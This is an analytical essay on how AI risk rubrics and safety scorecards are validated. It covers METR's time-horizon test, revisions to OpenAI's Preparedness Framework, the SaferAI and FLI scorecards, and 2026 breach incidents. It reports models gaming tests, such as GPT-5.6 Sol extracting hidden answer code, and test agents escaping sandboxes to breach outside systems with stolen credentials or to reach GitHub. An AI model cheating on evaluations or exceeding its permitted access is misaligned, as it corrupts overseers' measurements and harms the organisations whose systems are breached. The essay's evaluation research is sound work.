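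A registration should also specify how large an effect would matter, and in what units. In a post on lessons from the trial, METR (2026) gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the difference in Hong's trial runs from about −10 to +7 points, which rules out an uplift of 15. But the same data are also consistent with AI more than doubling the success rate, because doubling a very low rate adds only a few points. Someone who chose between the difference and the ratio after seeing the data could call the trial either reassuring or inconclusive.

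Studies like this are too slow for most release decisions, because companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies launched four new leading models while it was running. Reusing a frozen protocol would at least save design time in the next trial and make its results comparable with the first.

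### When a model breaks the scoring rule

A rule fixed in advance may work poorly on behaviour that researchers didn't expect, or didn't expect so often. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by its time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that it completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

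METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's standard rule counts such attempts as failures. METR had therefore foreseen cheating, but no public model had cheated as often as Sol in the same test setup. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

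| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The choice also changes the model's ranking. According to Transformer, GPT-5.6 Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos at 11.3 hours. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

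Because METR already had a standard rule, nobody could reasonably accuse it of choosing the figure it liked best, but the rule couldn't settle what the figure meant. When a model cheats on an attempt, we don't know whether it would have succeeded by working honestly. If it would have failed every time, the right estimate is 11.3 hours, and if it would have succeeded every time, the right estimate is over 270 hours. Apart from sampling error and undetected cheating, the answer lies somewhere in between. Leaving the attempts out may not be a fair compromise, because a model may cheat mostly on tasks it can't solve. It also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks.

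METR published all three figures and considered none of them robust. It concluded from other evidence, including test scores that OpenAI supplied, that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of rival models. Anyone registering a rubric study could plan for the same problem by naming a default rule for cases that don't fit, and by committing to also report results under the most lenient and the strictest treatment if such cases exceed, say, 5% of the sample.

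### OpenAI's thresholds before and after a model reached one

Companies also have to fix rules for events they haven't seen. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out levels of danger from Low to Critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI called its estimates of the levels "speculative". It revised them in version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), well before it judged that any model had reached Critical. The table compares some of the wording. (A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.)

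| Subject | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical in cybersecurity, first condition | The model develops working zero-day exploits "across all software projects" | It does so "in many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| Critical in cybersecurity, second condition | The model plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets, given only a goal | Unchanged |
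| Critical in biology and chemistry | One condition is that the model enables "anyone" to create a known threat | No such condition |
| Persuasion | Four levels | Removed |
| Replicating and surviving without human control | One way to reach Critical in autonomy | A subject for research, with no Critical threshold |
| Release of a model | Only if its risk after safeguards is Medium or lower | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |

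The revision made some thresholds stricter and others looser. A model can reach the new Critical level in cybersecurity without being able to break all software, so the extra precautions apply earlier. In biology, helping novices create a known threat now counts only as High. The release rule is also harder for outsiders to check, because it now depends on a judgement ("sufficiently minimize") instead of a level on the scale.

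Version 2 contains at least one leftover from the beta. It still justifies the Critical cyber threshold by the danger of exploits for "all software", although the threshold no longer requires such exploits. An editor comparing the two texts line by line would probably have noticed this.

The cyber threshold had its first real case in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for an unreleased model called Astra. It confirmed the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), quoting the wording of version 2. The evidence included a perfect score on a test of exploiting known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer ones, during which Astra found two previously unreported flaws. In separate expert-led assessments,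 Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

Astra's grade is less certain under the beta. A browser and an operating system fall far short of "all software projects", so this evidence would not meet the first condition. Astra could still be Critical under the second, which has the same wording in both versions. OpenAI doesn't say which condition it relied on, though its summary of Astra's abilities closely follows the first. If it relied on the first, the revision may have determined the grade.

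Even under version 2, raters could disagree about what counts as "many" systems. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that a later model, also rated Critical, helped to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop exploits for 948 in the Linux kernel. That is a lot of flaws, but in only two pieces of software. Erring towards Critical seems wise when missing a dangerous model would be so harmful. Defining "many" with a number would still help, and someone would need to choose that number before testing the next model.

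OpenAI had expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was still rewriting the document on 18 August, two weeks before it graded Astra by the 2025 wording. Keeping that wording let outsiders compare the decision with a text written 16 months earlier.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI followed the rule for the Critical level. Version 2 requires the company to halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a "Critical standard". OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted a large training run on 28 August under new security requirements. It judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release and, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), released the model on 3 September. OpenAI did not say in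 the September announcement whether the new security requirements were the Critical standard.

### Learning or moving the goalposts

The case for revision is strongest where the old wording was unworkable. Nobody can test a model on all software, so the beta's first condition for Critical was almost impossible to confirm. The revised wording, "many hardened real-world critical systems", is vague but testable. Events can also expose risks that were underestimated when a rubric was written. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) concludes that sandboxes, the sealed environments in which OpenAI tests models, aren't enough on their own to contain highly capable models. It would be foolish to ignore that lesson just to keep a rubric's text stable.

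Critics of revision point out that a company knows a great deal about its coming models when it rewrites the rules for them. In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm. A threshold that looks likely to delay a product is an obvious candidate for rewording, and the people who reword it may sincerely believe they are correcting a mistake. The new wording isn't necessarily clearer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, calls that version's High threshold for cybersecurity vague and its Critical threshold extremely high.

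OpenAI's removal of persuasion is harder to defend than its change to the cyber threshold. OpenAI argues that persuasion risks don't meet its criteria for severe harm and often need a response from society as a whole. The blogger thezvi replies in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the need for a wider response does not excuse the company from acting. OpenAI's definition of severe harm barely changed between the versions, so it can't explain why persuasion qualified in 2023 but not in 2025. The more likely reason is that version 2 added criteria, such as that a harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. These criteria may be reasonable, but OpenAI cites no test results showing that persuasion had become less of a concern. Under the new framework, no level of persuasive ability triggers a safeguard.

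Version 2 also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Stating these conditions in advance is better than inventing them under pressure, but they tie OpenAI's standard partly to its competitors' conduct and leave the judgment about overall risk to OpenAI itself.

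The same dispute surrounds Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Outside reviewers concluded that Anthropic had also weakened an earlier commitment to pause. Comparing each version's trigger, required action and exceptions would show whether a change loosened the commitment or made it more precise. A change by one company may also spread to the other, since OpenAI notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's policy.

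A useful test of any revision is whether the people making it could have known whom it would favour. Hong and colleagues could change a threshold after their trial ended because they didn't know which group would benefit. A company can't forget its own test results, but it could ask an outside panel that hasn't seen them to approve new wording. The panel's decision would be more credible than the company's, even if both chose the same words.

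### A procedure for revising a rubric

A rubric's owner can correct mistakes and still let outsiders track progress, as long as nobody can confuse the versions. The first step is to number and date each version and keep the old ones public. The AEA RCT Registry (2025), which economists use to register experiments, has a change log of this kind. An entry from September 2025 shows that researchers removed one analysis plan, and gives the file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents. In practice, any edit to the file changes the hash, so outsiders can check whether their copy is the original.

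The owner should state the reason for each change and the evidence behind it, because a hash only shows that the file changed. For example, the owner could write "We replaced 'all software projects' because no test could confirm it, and we expect more models to reach Critical as a result" rather than just "We clarified the threshold." Readers could later check whether more models did reach Critical.

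A revised rubric should apply only to cases that nobody has yet graded for a decision. If a company is already testing a model, it should finish under the old version and may add a grade under the new one. If the old version misses an urgent danger, the company could make an exception and add precautions at once, but it should not use the exception to remove any.

The last step is to regrade old cases under both texts. OpenAI did something similar on a small scale after releasing Astra. It updated some of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI (2026) then added a dated note about the change to Astra's system card, a public report on the model's safety, and put Astra's results on the updated tests in an appendix.

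A hypothetical example shows why regrading matters. Suppose raters grade twelve company frameworks in 2026 with version 1 of a rubric, and the companies' revised frameworks in 2027 with version 2. The average grade rises from 1.5 to 2.1 on a scale where A is 4 and F is 0, and the companies announce an improvement of 0.6. The raters then grade the 2026 frameworks with version 2 and the 2027 frameworks with version 1.

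| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 frameworks | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 2027 frameworks | 1.7 | 2.1 |

The new wording raised the average by 0.4 in both years, and the companies' own changes raised it by 0.2, so two thirds of the apparent improvement came from the rubric. With real data, the two rows might show different gaps, which would mean that the new wording suits some documents better than others. The organisers should then publish the whole table rather than reduce it to one correction.

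Averages can also hide changes that matter. If three frameworks rise from D to C under the new text and three others fall from C to D, the average stays the same, but a regulator who inspects companies graded below C would inspect different ones. A regrading report should therefore list every case that crosses a cut score.

For a dozen frameworks, three raters grading seven criteria would need to give 1,008 grades to fill in the table, which is feasible. They should not know which year a document comes from. Because they may remember their first grade, half should start with one text and half with the other, so an even number of raters would be better. For thousands of agent transcripts, the organisers could regrade a random sample and add every case near a cut score. If a revision removes a whole criterion, as OpenAI did with persuasion, someone should keep grading new models on the old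 one for a while to check whether the danger has grown since the company dropped it.

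## Comparing scores with other measures and later events

To find out whether raters who agree are also right, someone has to compare their scores with something outside the rubric.

### The missing gold standard

Convergent evidence is agreement between scores from different instruments that aim to measure the same construct. If two institutes write separate rubrics and both put the same company last, each has more reason to trust its own ranking. Criterion evidence is agreement between scores and either an outside outcome or a measure that people already trust. For example, a bank can check its credit scores against later loan defaults. Criterion evidence is usually stronger, because two rubrics can share a mistake, while a loan default doesn't depend on anyone's rubric.

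Many AI risks have no equivalent of a loan record to compare scores with, so *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* left out criterion validity. The October 2026 review covers 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception. Strategic deception has no gold standard, meaning a test that everyone already accepts as detecting it.

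The review's own scoring has the same gap. Three of the researchers rated each study's construct, content and external validity as reasonable, cautionary or insufficient. Fixed rules then turned the ratings into a label for each property, from "speculative" to "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". The researchers acknowledge that nobody can validate these rules, because there is no independent standard for how plausible loss of control is.

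They could change the scoring and see which labels moved. The label for situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was "weakly implausible". It became "highly implausible" under more conservative scoring and could become "weakly plausible" under more generous scoring. This shows how much the label depends on the scoring, but without a criterion no one can say which version is closest to the truth.

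Rubrics for company practice are easier to check against outside evidence. Companies publish documents, release models and have accidents, and outsiders can observe at least some of this. Several organisations also grade the same companies, so their scores can be compared.

### How two scorecards arrive at their grades

Stelling and colleagues' scorecard from SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation, covers only the text of each company's safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers company conduct more broadly.

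| | SaferAI | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The published framework | Public documents, test results, news reports and a company survey |
| Companies | Twelve | Nine |
| Criteria | 65, with fixed weights | 37 indicators in six domains, which each reviewer weights freely |
| Scale | 0% to 100% for each criterion | A letter grade for each domain |
| Raters | One researcher for each area, then two who check the scores | Seven outside experts, not all of whom grade every domain |
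| What readers can see | Every score, with quotations and reasons | Average grades and some of the reviewers' comments |

SaferAI's scale has seven levels, at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. The levels are closer together at the ends because, according to Stelling and colleagues, distinguishing no mention from a bare mention takes more precision than distinguishing two middling efforts. Once they average the scores, though, the numbers also determine how much each improvement adds to a company's overall score. Going from 25% to 50% on one criterion adds two and a half times as much as going from 0% to 10% on another with the same weight, but nothing in the method shows that it reduces risk two and a half times as much.

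One researcher scored the criteria on identifying, analysing and treating risks, and another scored those on governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until disagreements were minimal. This review probably caught many mistakes, but it can't show how reliable the scores are, because the reviewers saw each score and its rationale before forming their own view, and because the process aimed for low disagreement. The method section gives no agreement statistic.

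The division of labour also affects comparisons between areas. A company that copied the best practice of every rival would score 75% on governance, but 39% to 54% in the other three areas. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can draw on precedents from other industries. That is plausible, but a different person also drafted the governance scores, and may have been more willing to give high marks for good examples. A second researcher could test this by scoring a sample from all four areas without seeing the existing scores. SaferAI has made this easy by publishing its reasoning for all 780 scores.

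Nobody outside the Future of Life Institute can run a similar check on the index, because the individual grades are confidential. A domain grade of C could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that some gave an A and others an F. Two reviewers could also both give a C for unrelated reasons, since each decides which indicators matter most. Confidentiality may help reviewers be frank about powerful companies. The institute could keep that protection and still publish an alpha for each domain, or the grades with the names removed.

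The institute converts letter grades to numbers on the scale that American universities use, where an A+ is 4.3, an A is 4.0 and an F is 0, and averages them. This assumes that the distances between grades are known. Without those distances, the letters can't always show which company is safer. Suppose two reviewers give one company an A and a D, and another a B and a C. If A to D are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, both companies average 2.5. If the drop in safety from C to D is twice as large as the other steps, D should be worth 0, and the first company's average falls to 2.0. If the drop from A to B is twice as large instead, A should be worth 5, and the first company's average rises to 3.0.

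Converting the averages back into letters can also turn a small change in score into a different grade. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ in the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to C in the summer 2026 edition, as its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28. The institute appears to round down, so 2.3 is the lowest C+. Even if all seven reviewers graded OpenAI in all six domains, raising about three of those 42 grades by one step would have kept it at C+. Between the editions, the panel gained a member and the index gained two indicators, and either change could have moved the score by that much.

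### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

Both scorecards grade the same five companies. The table also gives the index's grades for safety frameworks, the domain closest to what SaferAI measures.

| Company | SaferAI | Index, frameworks, winter 2025 | Index, frameworks, summer 2026 | Index overall, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ | C (2.28) |
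| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- | D+ (1.32) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C | C (2.01) |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D | F (0.65) |

SaferAI's order differs from the summer order for frameworks only in that Meta and Google DeepMind change places. Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orders, is therefore high:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.90

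Of the 120 possible orders of five companies, only five would agree this well or better. However, the two sets of scores aren't independent, which weakens this as convergent evidence. The institute takes its indicators for this domain from SaferAI, which also supplied evidence for the grading sheets, although the institute's reviewers chose their own grades. The result is therefore closer to agreement between two groups of raters with similar instructions than between two instruments. If SaferAI's indicators omit something important, neither set of scores will reflect it.

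Stelling and colleagues note that Meta ranks above Google DeepMind on their scorecard but below it on others. They explain that they score only explicit commitments in the frameworks, while other assessments also count things like safety research and model cards, the documents companies publish about a new model. They read Meta's framework as more explicit about how harm could occur and about monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

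The difference in scope can't be the whole explanation. In winter 2025, shortly after SaferAI had scored the frameworks, the index's reviewers graded frameworks as a separate domain under SaferAI's four headings, and they still put Google DeepMind a full letter grade above Meta. They may have cared less about discretionary phrasing, or their knowledge of each company's wider record may have influenced how they graded its framework. The confidential grades might show which explanation is right.

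Weights could also account for some of the difference. SaferAI weights its four areas equally, and Meta leads Google DeepMind by less than one percentage point. Google DeepMind is well ahead on treating risks (27% to 20%) but behind on the other three. If treating risks counted for 40% and each of the other areas for 20%, Google DeepMind would lead by 21.8% to 21.0%. A reviewer who was free to choose the weights and thought safeguards mattered most could have reached the opposite ranking from the same scores.

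Other scorecards add little evidence. AI Lab Watch, which Stelling and colleagues cite, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The older *AI Safety Policies*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, gave them 75% and 48%, before Google DeepMind had published its policy on scaling up its models responsibly. The scorecards use different scales, so Google DeepMind's drop from 75% to 20% is not evidence that its practices got worse.

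An outside check would be most useful for G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that placed third in SaferAI's ratings with 24%. SaferAI discloses in a footnote that it helped write G42's framework. G42 may have scored well because it got good advice, but SaferAI both gave that advice and decides what counts as good. The index can't provide an outside check because it doesn't grade G42.

Stelling and colleagues expect frameworks that do well on their 65 criteria to also do well on broader rubrics such as GovAI's. This convergent prediction would take little work to test. Raters who had not seen SaferAI's scores would grade the twelve frameworks on GovAI's seven criteria, and a researcher would compare the two rankings. With twelve frameworks, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.6 to be unlikely to arise by chance. A low correlation would not necessarily count against GovAI's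 rubric, because SaferAI scores only whether a commitment is present, while GovAI's raters must judge whether the framework would keep risks acceptable.

### The breaches of 2026

Two scorecards can agree because they rest on the same assumptions about what a safe company looks like, so comparing scores with later events is a harder test. In July 2026 two companies disclosed that their models had broken into the systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials in the break-in at Hugging Face after getting out of a test environment that had limited network access for installing software, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI AI Model Escapes Test Environment and Accesses Company Systems* (2026). Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported that three Claude models had breached three organisations, according to Sinkewicz's *Anthropic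 says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing* (2026).

These events suit a test of the index quite well. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before either disclosure, so the breaches can't have influenced the grades, even though the earliest of Anthropic's dates from April. If good grades mean careful testing, companies with good grades should have fewer breaches than the rest.

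Anthropic and OpenAI, which disclosed breaches in July, have the two best grades of the nine companies rather than the two worst. There are 36 possible pairs, so a pair chosen at random would be the top two once in 36 times. If Google DeepMind and Meta, third and fourth in the index, also count as having disclosed breaches of this kind, the four companies with disclosures are the top four. There are 126 ways to choose four companies from nine, so a random choice would match this pattern once in 126 times. Press reports on the July disclosures describe only Anthropic and OpenAI, so 1 in 36 is the safer figure. However, nobody predicted the pattern in advance, and breaches at the worst-graded companies would have seemed just as striking. Allowing for either pattern doubles the probabilities to 1 in 18 and 1 in 63.

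The calculation assumes that the other companies had no such breaches. No report of one appears to exist, though some reported incidents come close. Colville reviewed Chinese developers' published technical papers in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, and none of them describes a breach of an outside party's systems. DeepSeek and Z.ai both describe agents that used network access left open in their test environments to look for answers elsewhere. DeepSeek's model reached the code-sharing site GitHub after being denied other routes. Baptista and Chen report in *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* that Reuters examined more than 200 documents and found no evidence that agents running on Chinese models had escaped to the wider internet by themselves.

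The nearest case for Alibaba comes from a test by the Canadian company Cohere. According to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*, Cohere said that a Qwen model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing. The attempt failed because the test environment had no internet connection, and critics questioned Cohere's method. The nearest case for xAI happened in ordinary use. Playtech's *Grok, inteligența artificială a lui Elon Musk, a încercat să acceseze e-mailuri* describes 31 attempts by Grok Bot to read accounts that employees of a security firm had connected to it, at times when nobody had asked it to. The firm's controls stopped every attempt, and xAI said that the behaviour was a product feature. There seems to be no comparable case for Mistral.

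In a further event reported by Inc. Russia, more than a dozen agents running in Tencent's cloud made about 2,800 attempts to get into Amap, a map service that Alibaba owns, between 28 September and 8 October. There was no sign that the agents reached closed systems, and the researchers who detected them could not tell which model was behind them. Outcome data will often have gaps like this, so whoever runs the test has to decide beforehand how to treat them.

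The definition of a breach needs the same care. If the test had counted any agent that got around a network restriction, the list would have included DeepSeek, which ranks eighth of nine in the index, and the pattern would no longer hold.

### Why the pattern does not count against the index

A more capable model can break into more systems, and the best-graded companies also make some of the most capable models. The security firm Irregular found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a different test. Capability is a good explanation for OpenAI's breach, because its agents exploited a previously unknown flaw. It explains Anthropic's less well, because those models got in through weak passwords and unprotected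 access points, which a weaker model could probably have exploited. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's Mythos.

Companies that test more get better grades in the index's risk assessment domain, but they also have more chances for something to go wrong. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Suspends Cyber Evaluations After Finding Claude Accessed Real Company Systems* reports that Anthropic found its three breaches by reviewing 141,006 test sessions. That is one breach per 47,002 sessions. At the same rate, a company that ran 5,000 sessions would have only about a 10% chance of any breach, so its clean record would reflect how little it tested.

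Someone also has to notice a breach and then report it. Anthropic began its review only because of OpenAI's announcement, and two of the three organisations did not know about the intrusions until Anthropic contacted them. Without the review, Anthropic would probably still have appeared to have a clean record. In China, developers have to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. American federal law has no general duty of public disclosure either, as Colville points out, but Hugging Face could speak openly about what had happened to it, and did so before OpenAI. The chance that the public hears of a breach at a company is therefore a product:

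chance of a known breach = chance of a breach × chance of noticing it × chance of disclosing it

Suppose a careful company has a 30% chance of a breach in a given year, an 80% chance of noticing it and a 90% chance of disclosing it. Its chance of a publicly known breach is 21.6%. A careless company has a 60% chance of a breach but only a 20% chance of noticing it and a 30% chance of disclosing it, so its chance of a publicly known breach is 3.6%. The careless company is twice as likely to have a breach but one sixth as likely to have one that becomes public.

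The index's grades closely follow companies' openness. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and those five have the best overall grades. That match would occur by chance once in 126 times. Answering helped a company's grade because it is one of the 37 indicators and because the answers gave reviewers more to credit. Another indicator covers the reporting of serious incidents. A company that tells the public more will tend to have both a better grade and a longer list of known accidents.

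The breaches don't show that the index is wrong about which companies are careful, but they do rule out taking a good grade to mean that a company is unlikely to be in the news for a breach. The top two companies were both in the news for one within two months. A fairer test would compare breaches per thousand sessions, on tasks of the same difficulty, with one outside team checking every company's records.

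### When a correct warning looks mistaken

Even with complete records, severity and capability rubrics would be especially hard to check against later events, because a high grade for danger can lead people to take precautions. If the precautions work, the harm never happens and the grade looks like a false alarm.

NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos only to a small number of trusted organisations because of the model's ability to find security flaws. If no disaster involving Mythos follows, that could mean either that its danger was overestimated or that the restriction worked.

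An accurate rubric can even appear to rank models in reverse order of risk if high grades trigger safeguards. Suppose raters correctly grade ten models as high-risk and ten as low-risk. Without safeguards, each high-risk model has a 40% chance of causing a serious incident, and each low-risk model has a 10% chance. The high grade triggers safeguards that cut the 40% to 5%. On average, there will be 0.5 incidents among the high-risk models and one among the low-risk models. A researcher who looked only at incidents would wrongly conclude that the grades were reversed.

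Banks have a similar problem, because they don't learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. Some lenders could afford to find out by accepting a few of those applicants at random. Nobody should release dangerous AI models at random, so researchers need other evidence.

One way to check a danger grade is to compare it with what a model does before safeguards are added. Anthropic ran its cyber tests without the protections it puts on public versions, to measure the models' underlying abilities. A danger grade should predict the results of such tests, whatever happens after release. However, testing this way is risky, and Anthropic says the missing protections would have blocked the three breaches.

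Blocked attempts at misuse are also informative. If safeguards stop a thousand serious attempts in a month on a model graded high-risk and five on a model graded low-risk, the grades have some support even though neither model did any harm. The companies hold these figures, so this evidence again depends on disclosure.

With enough cases, researchers could use a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cut score. Suppose a company restricts every model that scores 60 or more on a danger scale. Models that score 58 and 62 are probably almost equally dangerous, but only the second gets the restrictions. If models just above the cut cause much less harm than models just below it, the restrictions are the likely reason, and researchers can allow for their effect when they evaluate the scores. The design needs dozens of cases near the cut, so it wouldn't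 work for a handful of leading models, but it might for a company that scores thousands of separate uses of its agents.

For a company-practice rubric, the precaution may be an inspection. If a regulator inspects a company because it got a D, and the company then repairs its safeguards, the D will predict failure poorly. The regulator should at least record what it did after each grade. Otherwise, someone who studies the grades five years later won't be able to tell whether a company that got a D and didn't fail was graded wrongly or made repairs because of the grade.

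### Writing to the rubric

A company can edit its safety framework much more easily than a borrower can fake years of repayments. Once companies know the criteria, they can revise their frameworks to match. Their grades then rise, and the link between grades and conduct gets weaker.

The graders tell companies how to raise their scores. The Future of Life Institute's website lists ways to do so "with relatively modest effort", and SaferAI offers a suggestion for each of its 780 scores. Both organisations want companies to change, and some of the suggestions would be hard to follow without real change. The institute advises OpenAI, for example, to remove its leadership's power to overrule the company's safety advisory group. Other suggestions ask mainly for a document, such as a published whistleblowing policy, and a company could publish a good one while still discouraging complaints. The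 institute believes that something like this has happened at Meta, where it rates the written policy as reasonable but says that enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement undermines it.

Meta's grade for its safety framework rose from D+ to C- between the winter and summer editions, and the institute credits the company with giving more detail on identifying risks and modelling threats. A grade based on the document would rise whether Meta is analysing threats better or only describing the same analysis at greater length.

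SaferAI's scoring also gives firm promises more credit than discretionary language, so a company can raise its score by replacing "may" with "will", whether or not it keeps the promise. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. A draft of xAI's framework had also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the cyber thresholds, and the final framework, published the month after the model's release, no longer contained them. Laws that fine companies for breaking their own frameworks should, if enforced, make empty promises more expensive.

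Schools limit teaching to the test partly by keeping some questions secret, and the same defence would work for AI risk rubrics. A grader could publish most of its criteria and hold back a few that cover the same construct, then release those after grading and write new ones for the next round. If a company's average rises by 20 points on the published criteria but by only two on the hidden ones, most of the gain probably came from writing to the rubric. If both rise by about the same amount, the company has more likely improved. Companies could fairly object if criteria they hadn't seen affected their published grade, so the grader could use the hidden criteria only as a check.

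The GovAI rubric's criteria are more general than SaferAI's, so no company can earn a good grade for robustness by adding one particular sentence. But a rater with only a general definition to go by may be more easily impressed by confident prose.

### Outcomes to predict in advance

Catastrophes are too rare, and breaches too dependent on disclosure, to be the only test of a rubric. Intermediate outcomes, which fall between the document and the final harm, happen often enough to count, and outsiders can observe many of them. The table lists some that a company's grade should predict.

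| Outcome | What a better grade should go with | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Effort needed to get past a model's safeguards | More hours or more attempts | Outside testers |
| Evaluation results for a new model | Publication by the promised date | Anyone |
| The next version of the company's framework | Fewer commitments weakened without a stated reason | Anyone who compares the texts |
| A promised outside audit | Completion on time | The auditor, or anyone if the report is public |
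| Test agents leaving their permitted network | Fewer cases per thousand sessions | One outside team with access to every company |
| Delay between a breach and a warning to the victim | Fewer days | The victim |

Testers can measure the first outcome without a company's cooperation. In November 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got past the safeguards on four major AI platforms and obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive, according to *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026). A record of only success or failure would be useless for testing grades here because the investigators succeeded on all four platforms, but the number of hours or attempts each one took could distinguish them.

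For events that either happen or don't, researchers can turn grades into probabilities before the event and score them afterwards. A common measure is the Brier score, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

Suppose researchers forecast a 90% chance that each of two companies with a B will publish its evaluation results on time, and a 40% chance for each of two companies with a D. Both B companies publish on time, and so does one of the D companies. The Brier score, where lower is better, is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.36 + 0.16) ÷ 4 = 0.135. Giving all four companies the average chance of 65% would have scored 0.198, so using the grades improved the forecast.

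It is easy to predict better than a forecaster who knows nothing, so evaluators should also compare a rubric with a forecast based on simple facts, such as whether the company published on time last year or how many people work there. If the simple forecast is just as accurate, the rubric may still be useful for explaining what is wrong with a framework, but it isn't needed for prediction.

The registration should include the forecasts along with the grades, and a reason for each forecast. For instance, a good grade for external scrutiny should predict finished audits, but there is no particular reason for it to predict how hard a model's safeguards are to bypass. If it predicted both equally well, the grade might reflect a general impression of the company.

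The small number of companies limits all these comparisons. With nine companies, a rank correlation between grades and an outcome has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant. Tracking six outcomes a year for each company would give 270 results after five years, but the results would not be independent, since a company that publishes late one year will probably publish late the next. Researchers would also learn much more about those nine companies than about whether the rubric would work on others.
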